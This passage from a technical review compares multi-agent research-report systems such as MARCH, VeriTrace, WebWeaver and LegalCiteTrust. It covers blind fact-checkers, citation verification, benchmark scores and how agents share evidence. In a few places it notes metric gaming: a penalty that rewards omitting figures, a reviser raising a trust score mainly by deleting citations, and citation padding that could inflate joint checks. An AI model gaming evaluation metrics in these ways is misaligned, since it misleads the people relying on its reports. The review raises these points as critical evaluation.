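On 56 questions that asked for people of a certain profession born in a certain city, 17% of the names in the drafts were correct. The joint version raised this to 29%, the factored version to 32% and the two-step version to 36%. On 55 harder lists, such as Mexican animated horror films, the share rose from 12% to 15% when the checker saw the draft and to 21% or 22% when it did not.

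Hiding the draft helped on both tasks, but the sets of questions were small. Separating planning from answering may explain part of the difference.

The team then had the model write short biographies, and a separate model with access to reference texts checked each fact. The score is the percentage of facts it found supported. Multiplying the average scores by the average number of facts gives rough counts per biography:

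| Version | Score | Supported facts | Unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft without checking | 55.9 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Questions answered with the draft in view | 60.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Questions answered without the draft | 63.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| The same, then compared with the draft | 71.4 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Hiding the draft raised the score by 2.9 points. An extra step that compared each independent answer with the draft raised it by another 7.7 points. So the checker should not see the draft while it looks for the answer, but some agent has to see both the answer and the draft afterwards.

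The wording of the questions also affects accuracy. With the draft hidden, 22% of the names on the harder lists were correct when the checker answered open questions, compared with 19% for yes-or-no questions. A yes-or-no question repeats the claim to the checker, and Dhuliawala and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to agree with such claims whether they were right or wrong.

The checker in these experiments had no documents, so it could only compare the model's answers with other answers the model gave from memory. This works when a model answers separate questions more accurately than it writes the draft. About 17% of the names in Llama's lists were correct, but it correctly answered about 70% of the individual questions about those names.

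A report checker also needs sources. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a later version that answers its questions from retrieved documents, searches again when its confidence is low, and flags claims it cannot verify.

A checker that has documents may not rely on them. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026), checkers often kept their verdict after researchers removed the evidence for it, apparently because they had learned the fact in training. The paper proposes training checkers on cases with the evidence missing. Hiding the draft wouldn't help here, because a writer and a checker that run on the same model may both have learned the same wrong figure.

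### MARCH: training with a checker that cannot see the answer

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCH*, combined a hidden draft with documents. Their method, developed at Alibaba, trains one model in three roles:

1. The solver reads a question and a set of retrieved documents, and writes an answer.
2. The proposer reads the answer and turns each important number in it into a question. It records the number as the expected reply.
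3. The checker receives the questions and the documents, but neither the solver's answer nor the expected numbers. It replies several times, and the most common reply counts.

Software then compares the checker's numbers with the solver's. The reward is

R = 0 if every number matches, and R = −1 otherwise.

An answer with one wrong number out of twenty therefore gets the same penalty as an answer with all twenty wrong. Training uses both the solver's and the checker's text to make the model incur the penalty less often, and requires no answer key.

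The team trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, once on biomedical questions and once on general ones. In the tests below, a much larger model judges whether Llama's answers agree with the documents it received.

| Test | Before training | Biomedical training | General training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth and FaithBench, average consistency | 55.20 | 74.93 | 75.23 |
| FACTS Grounding | 57.09 | 85.23 | 80.12 |

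These gains are large but probably slightly overstated, because the team evaluated the model on the test benchmarks every 20 training steps and reported the version with the highest average.

The paper does not show how much of the gain comes from hiding the answer. Its ablations vary the penalty, the underlying model and whether training also updates the checker. Neither the ablations nor the appendices include a checker that can read the solver's answer.

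Other parts of the training also matter a great deal. Replacing the all-or-nothing penalty with one proportional to the share of wrong numbers lowered the average over seven tests from 61.25 to 55.46. In another comparison, using rewards of 0 and 1 instead of −1 and 0 lowered the average from 59.06 to 50.42, although both schemes rank answers in the same order.

The questions can also give the checker information about the draft. In one published example, the solver wrote that 52–59% of patients with a form of parkinsonism found in Guadeloupe have hallucinations. The proposer asked for the lower and upper ends of the range. The checker found 52% for one group of patients and 59% for another, and gave those as the two ends. Both numbers matched the draft, but the solver had created the range itself by combining the figures for the two groups.

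Because the proposer asks only about numbers, the check can miss other errors. If a draft claims that "costs fell 12%", the checker will find 12 in the ministry's sentence, and no one will notice that the figure covers only two of nine regions. In the Guadeloupe answer, the proposer asked nothing about the claim that eating soursop is associated with the disease.

The penalty also favours answers with fewer numbers. If each number has an independent chance p of failing to match, an answer with n questions escapes the penalty with probability

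(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 5%, that is about 60% for ten questions and 86% for three. The average number of questions did fall during training, but telling the proposer to write at least three largely stopped the decline. In a report, the same pressure could teach a writer to leave out figures the reader needs. But the model did more than learn to say less, since its accuracy on questions that require facts from several documents rose from 19% to 36% with biomedical training and to 38% with general training.

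In these tests, the trained model answered without the proposer or the checker. MARCH therefore gives its users a more careful writer, but they would have to run the other two roles again to check each new report.

### One claim and its evidence

In Apodex 1.1 (Apodex, 2026), a lead agent sends parts of a task to other agents. A checker receives only one claim, the evidence for it and any requirement that applies, such as a format the user asked for. It tries to refute the claim by looking for counterexamples, consulting a different kind of source, or checking names, dates, numbers and formulas.

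The previous version kept checkers from seeing the lead agent's working history, because a checker that sees the history tends to adopt its assumptions. Apodex considers this separation insufficient, because a checker that has to solve the whole problem again can make new mistakes, leaving the lead agent with two unreliable answers to reconcile. A checker with a narrow task also gives more useful feedback, because it can name the disputed claim, the evidence against it and the repair needed.

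Unlike the checker in MARCH, this one sees the claim. That brings back some of the risk that the checker will simply agree, which Dhuliawala and colleagues observed with yes-or-no questions. The instruction to attack the claim may or may not offset that risk. But a checker that sees both "costs fell 12%" and the ministry's full sentence can notice that the claim leaves out the regions, which a blind checker could miss because it only has to find the number.

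Apodex 1.1 also enforces some checking through software. When the lead agent works from an explicit plan, it can't submit a final answer until an independent checker has run. A later stage gathers the claims that survived, and a writer must qualify or omit any claim that it can't trace to evidence or a computation.

The main benchmark results compare a single agent with a whole team, so they don't separate the narrow checkers' contribution from the benefits of delegation and extra computation. Apodex left the final writing stage out of these tests and uses it only in its online products.

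### Letting the writer see everything and checking afterwards

If checking works well enough, a designer could leave the writer unrestricted and repair the report afterwards. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, tested such repairs on 72 Chinese legal research tasks. For each citation of a law or court case, their system asks whether the source exists (E), whether the report describes it faithfully (F) and whether it supports the claim (A). Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, and the trust score is the average over all citations of

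E × F × A.

In a real court case, one party argued that a transfer of land-use rights should be treated as a gift, and the court rejected the argument. One report cited the judgment as if the court had accepted it. Checking only that the case exists would not catch this error.

The writer was Qwen3.6 Plus with tools for searching laws and cases. A model then revised its reports using the results of either the existence check alone or all three checks.

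| Version | Trust | Support | Citations of laws | Citations of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 0.7433 | 0.4857 | 849 | 146 |
| Revised after the existence check | 0.8134 | 0.4487 | 751 | 104 |
| Revised after all three checks | 0.8883 | 0.4223 | 748 | 74 |

Support measures how much legal authority a report provides for the points it should cover. It fell by 13% with full feedback, while coverage of the required topics stayed broadly stable.

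Some of the lost material was useful. The scoring rules seem to give a nonexistent case full marks for applicability. If we correct for that and count partial support as half, the number of real cases that supported their claims fell from about 92 to at most 70. The reviser seems to have relied heavily on deletion, though it could have replaced bad citations with good ones.

Deletion alone raises the trust score, because it removes low marks from the average. A report with no citations would score a perfect 1. The reviser also received feedback from the same kind of checks that were later used to score its work, so the gain in the trust score partly measures how well it followed that feedback. The checks seem sound, since their labels matched a legal expert's about 90% of the time.

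In *VeriCite*, Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of verification more directly. Their system drafts an answer from five passages, then writes another answer from each passage that looks useful. A small separate model checks each statement against the passage it cites and discards those the passage does not imply. The writer then merges the rest into a final answer.

When Qian and colleagues removed verification from both stages, citation recall fell from 81.1% to 71.0% and citation precision from 74.6% to 67.0%. The share of expected answers in the text barely changed, from 41.63% to 41.59%. The test used Llama 3 8B and one set of ambiguous factual questions, and the citation scores probably come from a model much like the verifier.

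Even with verification, about a fifth of the statements lacked full support. The last step may be part of the cause, because the writer rewrites the verified statements and nothing checks the new wording. An editing agent at the end of a report pipeline creates the same problem, so the final check should come after the final edit.

The choice of checker also affected the citation F1 score, which combines recall and precision. On 200 questions, the score was 80.1 with the separate verifier, 73.0 when Llama checked its own statements, and 79.2 with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, as the checker. Llama may be more likely to accept statements it wrote itself, or it may just be a weaker checker.

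### Comparing restriction with verification

None of these studies directly compares a writer limited to assigned evidence with an unrestricted writer whose work goes through a checker. *VeriCite* comes closest, because it includes writers that received shortened versions of the passages. These are averages over five models and four sets of questions:

| What the writer received | Correctness | Citation F1 |
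|---|---|---|
| Five full passages | 27.0 | 46.7 |
| Summaries of the passages | 23.9 | 42.1 |
| Extracts from the passages | 23.2 | 39.7 |
| Full passages, with VeriCite's extra stages | 27.2 | 56.0 |

Shortening the evidence made both scores worse, while VeriCite improved the citations and kept correctness about the same. But five passages are a short input, so there was little distracting material to remove, and shortening them could easily cut details a statement needed. WebWeaver's writer, which did better with less evidence, had a much larger store to choose from.

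VeriCite did lose content on questions that ask how or why something happens, the type most like a report. With all five models, its answers contained fewer of the expected claims than the plain writer's, averaging 11.8% compared with 13.6%. The ablation didn't cover these questions, so verification may not be the cause.

*LegalCiteTrust* offers another indirect comparison. A writer that could search only laws had a trust score of 0.7951 and a support score of 0.3427. Adding case search raised support to 0.4857 but lowered trust to 0.7433. After revision with all three checks, the writer with both tools scored 0.8883 on trust and 0.4223 on support, both higher than the laws-only writer. Here, giving the writer more material and revising after checks worked better than withholding the material. However, the laws-only writer's work was not revised this way, and removing a whole type of source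 is a cruder limit than binding.

A fair comparison would need four versions of the same system: a restricted and an unrestricted writer, each with and without a checker. All four would have to share an evidence store, and the versions without a checker should get about as much extra computation as the checker uses.

Combining a restricted view with a checker might help less than their separate results suggest. Suppose 10 of 100 sentences are false, and a checker deletes 60% of the false sentences and 5% of the true ones. It removes 6 false sentences and 4.5 true ones. If a restricted view had already cut the false sentences to 5, the same checker would remove 3 false sentences and 4.75 true ones. As the writer becomes more reliable, it becomes more important for the checker to keep true sentences, or to send doubtful ones back to the writer instead of deleting them.

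Binding and checking are still worth combining. Binding can limit scope creep, which a checker that tests sentences against sources would miss. It also identifies the quotes to compare with each sentence. But the checker should be able to search the rest of the store too, or it will overlook a conflicting source that neither it nor the writer was shown.

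## Benchmark comparisons of complete systems

A complete system's benchmark score depends on its language model, search and planning as well as on what each agent sees. Comparing systems that run on the same model therefore reveals more about their design. Zhao and colleagues ran VeriTrace, WebWeaver and two other systems on Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, and scored the resulting reports on DeepResearch Bench.

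### VeriTrace and WebWeaver on the same model

| RACE score | VeriTrace | WebWeaver | FS-Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 52.60 | 50.77 | 48.03 |
| Comprehensiveness | 51.51 | 51.83 | 47.83 |
| Insight | 56.12 | 51.30 | 47.05 |
| Instruction following | 50.64 | 49.60 | 48.74 |
| Readability | 49.87 | 49.23 | 49.37 |

The VeriTrace and WebWeaver scores are averages of three runs. Their overall scores varied by only about 0.3 points between runs, so VeriTrace's 1.83-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the lead comes from insight, where VeriTrace earned about 128% of the reference report's rating and WebWeaver 105%. The small difference in comprehensiveness is within the normal variation.

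FS-Researcher, whose writer can open any file the system has collected, came last of the three with the small model. But with Claude Sonnet 4.5 it scored 53.94, well above the 50.58 that WebWeaver reached with the older Claude Sonnet 4. A small model may do worse when the writer can see everything, but FS-Researcher also searches and plans differently from the other two systems, and Zhao and colleagues ran it only once with the small model.

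On DeepConsult's business questions, VeriTrace won 81.1% of its comparisons with OpenAI's agent, WebWeaver won 75.2% and FS-Researcher won 72.8%. These figures average four qualities, and more than half of VeriTrace's lead over WebWeaver came from completeness, on which VeriTrace won 98.0% and WebWeaver 85.3%. On comprehensiveness, which DeepConsult scores separately, the two systems tied at 90.2%, and WebWeaver had the higher average rating.

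Four annotators from outside the team then compared VeriTrace's and WebWeaver's reports on 20 DeepResearch Bench tasks, without knowing which system had written which. Adding up their judgments gives 80 for each quality:

| Quality | VeriTrace better | Tie | WebWeaver better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insight | 55 | 24 | 1 |
| Readability | 46 | 32 | 2 |
| Instruction following | 32 | 37 | 11 |
| Comprehensiveness | 27 | 41 | 12 |

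The annotators agreed with the judge model about insight. They also clearly preferred VeriTrace for readability, although the judge's readability scores differed by less than a point. All four annotators rated the same 20 pairs of reports, so their ratings are weaker evidence than 80 separate comparisons would be. They did not rate whether the citations supported the text.

### What produced VeriTrace's lead

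Both VeriTrace and WebWeaver give their writers only part of the evidence, so the gap between their scores doesn't measure the value of a restricted view. VeriTrace enforces its limits more strictly, with a separate planner for each section and a filter on citations. But the ablations, which left the writing process unchanged, suggest its lead came mainly from the search.

| Part removed | Overall score | Searches compared with the full system |
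|---|---|---|
| None | 52.60 | 100% |
| Page-quality scores and the search strategies based on them | 50.52 | 122% |
| Major changes to the research plan | 51.28 | 98% |
| Interpretation of new findings | 50.75 | 41% |
| Links between concepts | 51.39 | 114% |
| All four | 49.80 | 54% |

The full system compares each new finding with earlier findings and notes which criteria remain open. Without that step, software appended the search agent's answers to the notes, and the planner no longer tracked which criteria were open and stopped searching too early.

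With all four parts removed, VeriTrace scored about a point below WebWeaver, even though its writers still worked from bound quotes. Insight fell by 4.35 points, which is most of the 4.82-point lead. The writing process alone therefore does not put VeriTrace ahead.

This result doesn't quite rule out the quality of the writer as an explanation, although Zhao and colleagues argue that it does. The stripped-down system made about half as many searches, so its writers probably had less to work with, and a better writing process could have made up for some of the loss. The writing process might also help only when the search has found good material. Swapping the evidence given to VeriTrace's and WebWeaver's writers could separate the effects of search and writing.

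The search controls also seem to help stronger models less. On about ten tasks where VeriTrace usually reorganised its research plan, blocking major changes to the plan lowered the score by 4.61 points with the 27B model but by only 1.43 with larger Qwen models. Limits on what writers see could also help stronger models less, but we can't tell from these ablations.

### Citation accuracy by backbone

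Changing the model affects citation accuracy far more than it affects overall quality. The WebWeaver figures here come from Li and colleagues:

| System | Backbone | Overall RACE score | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrace | Qwen3.5-27B | 52.60 | 68.46% | 134 |
| VeriTrace | DeepSeek-V4 | 55.77 | 73.28% | 236 |
| WebWeaver | Qwen3-30B | 46.77 | 25.00% | 27 |
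| WebWeaver | gpt-oss-120b | 48.11 | 66.14% | 65 |
| WebWeaver | Qwen3-235B | 50.62 | 78.25% | 167 |
| WebWeaver | Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.58 | 93.37% | 201 |

These numbers can't be used to rank the two designs, because no backbone was tested with both. Zhao and colleagues already have WebWeaver's reports from three runs on Qwen3.5-27B, so running FACT on those reports would provide the missing comparison. The table shows that good reports can have poor citations. WebWeaver's reports had almost the same overall quality with Qwen3-235B as with Claude Sonnet 4, but their citation accuracy differed by 15 points.

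Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-30B, the weakest of WebWeaver's backbone models, without changing the system's design. They had a stronger model work through thousands of research questions in WebWeaver and kept only the runs that finished and followed the required format. After they trained Qwen3-30B on about 3,300 planning examples and 3,100 writing examples, its citation accuracy rose from 25.00% to 85.90%.

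That 61-point gain is about nine times what Li and colleagues measured when they limited the writer to its section's evidence, though a model that starts at 25% has more room to improve. They attribute the small model's original trouble to long sequences of tool calls, in which it was unstable and often failed to follow instructions. WebWeaver's writer has to request its evidence by number, so a model that makes mistakes in those requests can miss quotes it needs. VeriTrace's software delivers the quotes, which may make its design easier for a weak model to use.

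WebWeaver's citations can also be poor with a larger model. In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran it on GPT-4.1 and measured a citation accuracy of 40.50%. They used a different judge, but that probably explains little of the drop from 93%, because their accuracy figures for the agents from OpenAI, Google and ByteDance were within about 6 points of Li and colleagues' figures. They may also have tuned WebWeaver less well than its developers did.

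Their own system, DualGraph, keeps a graph of what it has learned alongside the outline and uses gaps in the graph to choose its next searches. It writes each section from only the evidence cited for that section in the outline. LangChain's Open Deep Research, as Shi and colleagues describe it, gathers documents into one long input and writes the report in a single pass. All three systems ran on GPT-4.1:

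| System | Evidence the writer sees | Overall RACE score | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualGraph | The section's evidence | 51.50 | 56.23% |
| WebWeaver | The section's evidence | 45.20 | 40.50% |
| LangChain | All the gathered material | 42.92 | 59.83% |

The system whose agents saw the most had the lowest quality score and the highest citation accuracy. Many other differences between the systems could explain both results, but the results are no evidence that a restricted view reliably improves citations across designs.

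### Objections to FACT

Adding the knowledge graph raised DualGraph's quality scores but lowered its citation accuracy by nearly 4 points. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to FACT's counting method.

They object to effective citations because the measure rewards quantity. A report with eight citations can never score above eight, however well chosen they are. A system that cites several copies of the same article can score higher than one that removes the duplicates. The count also varies widely between evaluations. Google's Gemini agent averaged 111 effective citations in the original results, 165 on the later leaderboard that Li and colleagues used, and 53 when Shi and colleagues re-evaluated it with their own judge.

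They object to citation accuracy because FACT checks each citation separately. Suppose the council's report states that buses lose more range in Aldby than in neighbouring Norby, and cites both operators. Each page gives the figure for only one town, so neither supports the comparison on its own, and FACT would fail both citations. This could lower VeriTrace's score in particular, because its section planner has to attach at least two reference numbers to every claim.

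To test the objection, Shi and colleagues sampled 20 tasks and had the judge consider all of a claim's citations together. Accuracy was 90.51% with the knowledge graph and 90.41% without it, so the gap nearly disappeared. Both figures were far above the roughly 60% measured with FACT.

The large rise doesn't prove that most of the failed citations belonged to claims that combine sources. Suppose each citation has a chance q of supporting its claim alone, and a claim has k citations that succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one of them supports the claim is

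1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If q is 57% and k is 3, this comes to 92%. A writer could reach about 90% under joint checking just by attaching three citations to every claim, even if no claim needed more than one source. Joint checking would also pass a correct statement about Aldby's buses that cites both the operator's report and its page on ticket prices, while FACT would catch the useless link to the ticket prices. Publishing both figures would show how much of the difference comes from claims that need several sources and how much from padding, especially if the judge also recorded which claims no single source fully supported.

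### Newer benchmarks and leaderboards

DeepResearch Bench II replaces FACT with InfoRecall, which measures how much of the expected information a report contains. According to Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* leaderboard, the benchmark has 130 tasks based on published review articles, which the agents may not consult, and 9,287 expert-written criteria. InfoRecall comes closer to measuring coverage than anything in FACT, but it checks for expected facts, so it would probably miss invented ones.

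In Shi and colleagues' tests, WebWeaver scored 29.58% for InfoRecall and DualGraph 34.21%, both with GPT-4.1, while Google's agent scored 38.66%. *DRBench Pro* (2026), which collects results from several benchmarks, lists a score of 39.98% for OpenAI's o3-based agent and 33% to 39% for five other commercial agents. Low coverage is therefore common, and the two restricted designs, WebWeaver and DualGraph, may have scored lower because they used an older model. By August 2026, the best overall score on Mercor's leaderboard, which also covers analysis and presentation, was 56.1%, compared with 45.89% for the best system Shi and colleagues tested.

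On the original DeepResearch Bench, several systems had reached similar scores by spring 2026. In April, Du and colleagues listed Grep.ai's commercial agent in second place with 56.09 and added the open system MS-Agent with 55.31. VeriTrace's best score was 55.77, which Zhao and colleagues call the strongest reproducible open-source result in their comparison. Their comparison omits MS-Agent and AI-Q, the top two systems on the open-source leaderboard in May, according to Hirsch and colleagues.

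A high position on that leaderboard is weak evidence of good sourcing, since MS-Agent had low citation recall in Hirsch and colleagues' tests. They may, however, have used a different version from the one that scored 55.31. All these RACE scores come from the old Gemini judge, so they can't be compared with those on the current leaderboard.

### Measuring scope creep

RACE's instruction-following score measures scope creep only indirectly. A report that answers everything the council asked and then adds a chapter on purchase subsidies might lose few points for instruction following, and a judge might even reward the extra chapter as comprehensive.

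VeriTrace scored 1.04 points higher than WebWeaver on instruction following, but this also doesn't show that binding evidence to claims keeps sections on topic. When Zhao and colleagues removed VeriTrace's four search controls, its score fell by 1.36 points, even though the section planners still bound evidence to every claim.

*Dr. Bench* (2025) offers a more direct measure called SemanticDrift. It uses one list of keywords that a report on the topic should contain and another list that would suggest a digression. The score is

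SemanticDrift = λ × M + μ × D,

where M measures how far the core keywords are missing, D measures the use of digression keywords, and λ and μ are weights. The result runs from 0 to 1, and higher values mean more drift. For the council's report, "winter range" might be a core keyword and "subsidy" a digression keyword.

M measures omission, so a report that never mentions running costs would score badly even if every sentence stayed on topic. D alone comes closer to measuring scope creep, but it would still miss a paragraph on running costs in the chapter about winter reliability, because "running costs" is a core keyword for the whole report.

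*AgentCPM-Report* (2026) instead has a judge model rate a report's focus from 1 to 5. A report with "many irrelevant detours" gets 1. A report can still get 4 with small digressions that add value, and 5 with divergent material that is highly pertinent. Two accurate paragraphs on subsidies might therefore lower the score by only a point, or not at all.

Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Li and colleagues used these measures. A better test of whether the outline binds the writer would have a judge compare each section with its assignment and mark the sentences that fall outside it. The share of marked sentences would measure how far the writer strayed from the outline. The judge could then compare each section with the user's request in the same way, to detect whether the outline itself had strayed from the request.

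### Running costs

VeriTrace's model costs averaged $0.63 per report with Qwen3.5-27B and $1.96 with DeepSeek-V4, at May 2026 prices. A report took 57 minutes with Qwen3.5-27B and 41 minutes with DeepSeek-V4. A version that used a smaller Qwen model for every role cost more than the 27B version, at $0.74 per report, because it made more model calls and produced more text. These costs cover only the text that the models read and wrote, not web search fees.

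Shi and colleagues measured the tokens and time other systems used on 20 tasks. WebWeaver used about 1.5 million tokens and took 29 minutes per report, DualGraph used 2.5 million and took 37 minutes, and LangChain's system used 0.9 million and took 13 minutes. DualGraph used 67% of its tokens for searching and reading pages and 14% for writing.

A full view could make writing much more expensive. WebWeaver's writer takes about 25 steps per report. If it read an average evidence store of 67,000 tokens at every step, it would process

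25 × 67,000 ≈ 1.7 million tokens,

more than WebWeaver now uses for an entire report. The extra cost could still be modest, because providers often charge less for input that a model has recently processed. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the discounted price that Zhao and colleagues list is one-twelfth of the normal one.

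## Designs that give agents a wider view, and the reasons for them

Dividing the evidence keeps each writer's input short, but no writer sees everything the system has found. Suppose a planner sends the length of Aldby's longest daily route, 200 kilometres, to the chapter on running costs, and the buses' range in January, 180 kilometres, to the chapter on winter reliability. Both chapters could be accurate and properly cited, yet the council wouldn't learn that the buses can't complete the route in January.

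Builders who favour a wider view say divided work causes missed connections like this one, as well as repetition, contradictions between sections and uneven style. They disagree about which agents need to see more. Some want a single agent to do nearly everything, some want one writer to have all the findings, and others let separate writers work alone and then have an editor read the whole draft.

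### What builders observed and what they argued

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published an influential argument against dividing a task among agents. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagined two agents building a clone of the video game Flappy Bird. One misreads its assignment and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., while the other builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. Showing both agents the full request might prevent the misreading, but the bird and background could still clash in style because neither agent can see what the other has decided.

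Yan concluded that agents should share the full record of their work, and that a single agent working in sequence should be the default. Yan's essay draws on experience with coding agents and contains no measurements. Writing a report also involves unstated decisions. If one writer took "winter" to mean December to February and another took it to mean any day below zero, their figures would conflict even if each matched its source.

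Martin (2025) built Open Deep Research, a report-writing system, for LangChain, which publishes tools for building agents. In two early versions, several agents worked in parallel, each writing one section. The first version followed a fixed procedure and the second let the agents plan their research more freely, but both produced disjointed reports. Martin then moved all the writing to a single step at the end.

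According to LangChain's *Open Deep Research* (2025), the final writer receives a condensed version of the user's request and all the findings from the research agents. It sees every topic but reads other agents' accounts instead of the sources. If a research agent had dropped the words "in two of nine regions", the writer couldn't restore them. VeriTrace's writers, by contrast, see the original wording but only a few topics.

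The revised LangChain system scored 43.5 on DeepResearch Bench. Martin gives no scores for the earlier versions, so we can't tell how much the change helped. In Zhu and colleagues' FS-Researcher, by contrast, writing the report in one go made it less readable.

LangChain's early writers each had only their own material, and they also could not read the other sections, because all of them were writing at the same time. A system can have the first restriction without the second. VeriTrace's writers work in order, so each can read the end of the preceding text. In *AgentDisCo* (Jin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the writer likewise receives only the evidence for the current section but continues from the sections already written. Running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, that system scored 51.44 on DeepResearch Bench with 89% citation accuracy. It differs from LangChain's in too many ways to attribute the score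 to the order of writing, but it shows that writers with restricted evidence can produce well-rated reports.

LangChain still divides the searching among several agents. When one agent handled a request to compare three AI companies, it carried the search results on all three through every step and searched less deeply on each. LangChain reports that a single agent produced worse answers to such requests, but gives no figures.

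Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a similar division. A lead agent plans the research and starts several subagents, which search separately and return findings for the lead agent to combine into a report. A citation agent then receives the report and the documents, and works out where each citation belongs.

On Anthropic's internal test, this system outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. Most of the gain may come from using more tokens. In a separate analysis of a test that involved finding obscure facts, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while single agents used about 4 times as many. The comparison also provides little evidence about writing, because a single lead agent puts the report together even in the multi-agent system.

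Anthropic found that subagents sometimes duplicated work when the search was divided among them. When the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others investigated supply chains in 2025. Clearer assignments reduced this duplication. To avoid losing details as findings pass between agents, Anthropic also recommends that subagents save their work in files and give the lead agent a reference, an arrangement similar to an evidence store.

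Cognition has since softened its position. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, still finds little practical use for groups of agents that write in parallel, but reports good results when several agents contribute advice and only one writes. Devin's code reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each change that Devin proposes, and about 58% of these bugs are severe. The reviewer works best when it starts without the coding agent's history. Yan suggests that a shorter input leaves the model more attention for the code, and that a reviewer that hasn't seen the instructions is freer to question them. The coding agent, which knows what the user asked for, then decides which of the reviewer's points to act on.

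That is an argument for restricting a checker's view, and it comes from the company that had urged agents to share everything. Yan gives no figures for a reviewer that shares the history, so how much the restriction helps is unknown. All three companies prefer to have one agent write. Their experience is stronger evidence against SearchArt's parallel chapters than against VeriTrace, whose writers take turns.

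### When each agent holds part of the answer

Missed connections are easier to measure than style, because researchers can build tasks whose answer depends on combining facts. Psychologists have used such tasks since 1985 to study how groups of people make decisions. In a "hidden profile" test, everyone knows some facts that favour a wrong answer, and each person also has a private fact. The group can find the right answer only by combining the private facts, but nobody knows which facts are private. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 review of these studies, which found that groups spent much more time on the facts everyone knew than on private ones.

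Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave 65 such tasks to groups of language-model agents. In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know that West City has a bridge and well-supplied hotels, that East Town has a tunnel and shelter, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill.

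Across 15 models, the groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. The gap is probably wider than in ordinary work because the researchers designed the shared facts to mislead. They also kept most tasks only if GPT-4.1 usually failed without the private facts and usually succeeded with them.

On 18 of the tasks, Li and colleagues then tried different ways of getting the agents to share what they knew.

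| How the agents exchanged facts | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarised each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent shared one or two facts and a doubt about the leading option, for two rounds | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent disclosed everything at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could combine the facts once they had them, and failed mainly because they did not mention them to each other. Telling agents to share information helped less than forcing them to. In a separate test on three tasks, GPT-4.1 agents told to share all their information reached only 46.7%.

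Report pipelines with an evidence store avoid much of this problem, because software collects every finding and no agent has to volunteer anything. The outline planner in VeriTrace reads the findings from the whole search, so it resembles an agent in the last row of the table. It could notice that the Aldby route is longer than the January range and assign both records to one section. If it doesn't, the connection is probably lost, because the writers don't discuss the evidence with each other. Yan lists as unsolved the related problem of how an agent can report a discovery that should change the other agents' work.

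Whether the planner can make the connection depends on what the findings preserve. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, illustrate this with two agents checking an order. One knows which of two connector types the customer ordered, and the other knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent will estimate a 50% chance of a match, whatever it sees. Exchanging these estimates tells them nothing, while exchanging the types settles the question. The information lost by reporting estimates instead of facts is

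H(answer | estimates) − H(answer | facts),

where H is the uncertainty that remains, measured in bits. Here it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is all there was to learn. In an experiment that also involved capacity and temperature, combining the agents' estimates gave 44 correct answers out of 60, and passing on the specifications gave 60.

A finding such as "the range is adequate for most routes" has the same weakness as the estimates. A planner that reads it alongside "the routes are of moderate length" cannot see that the two conflict, but it could if the findings were "180 km in January" and "longest route 200 km". A planner that works from findings therefore needs the figures rather than a reader agent's verdict on them.

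Letting an agent request what it needs can also help. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, one agent had a manual and another had an error code to look up. With a limit of 64 tokens on what they could send, the agents answered 74 of 100 questions correctly when the agent with the manual sent entries without having the code, and all 100 when the other agent sent the code first. WebWeaver's writer can make such requests, but VeriTrace's has to work with the quotes it receives. The benefit depends on the agent making the request. Gemma, a small Google model, left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges and did no better than it did without requests.

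Sending an agent everything may require more computation as well as a longer input. When a model received a complete table of 1,024 entries in compressed form, it answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly, although the table always contained the answer. It answered all 25 correctly when it could reason for up to eight times as long. This evidence is limited to artificial puzzles and models with at most 27 billion parameters.

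### LongCat-DeepResearch

The Chinese company Meituan built a system that gives agents a wider view at several stages. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), three planners separately search the web and read sources before any of them proposes a structure. A judge agent merges the three proposals, a critic looks for missing questions, and a reviser produces the final plan. The plan lists each section's scope, research questions, required cases and suggested sources.

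Each section then goes to a researcher, which sees the user's question, the whole plan and its own assignment. It searches further and writes the section from what it has read. LongCat has no reader agent or section planner between the source page and the writer, which removes two of the points at which VeriTrace could lose "two of nine regions". But the researchers work in parallel, and none of them sees the others' text or evidence.

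Software joins the sections without changing them. A global editor reads the full draft, finds repetition and conflicts, and decides which section should keep each piece of repeated material. Local editors then carry out its instructions. Each sees the whole draft but rewrites only its own section.

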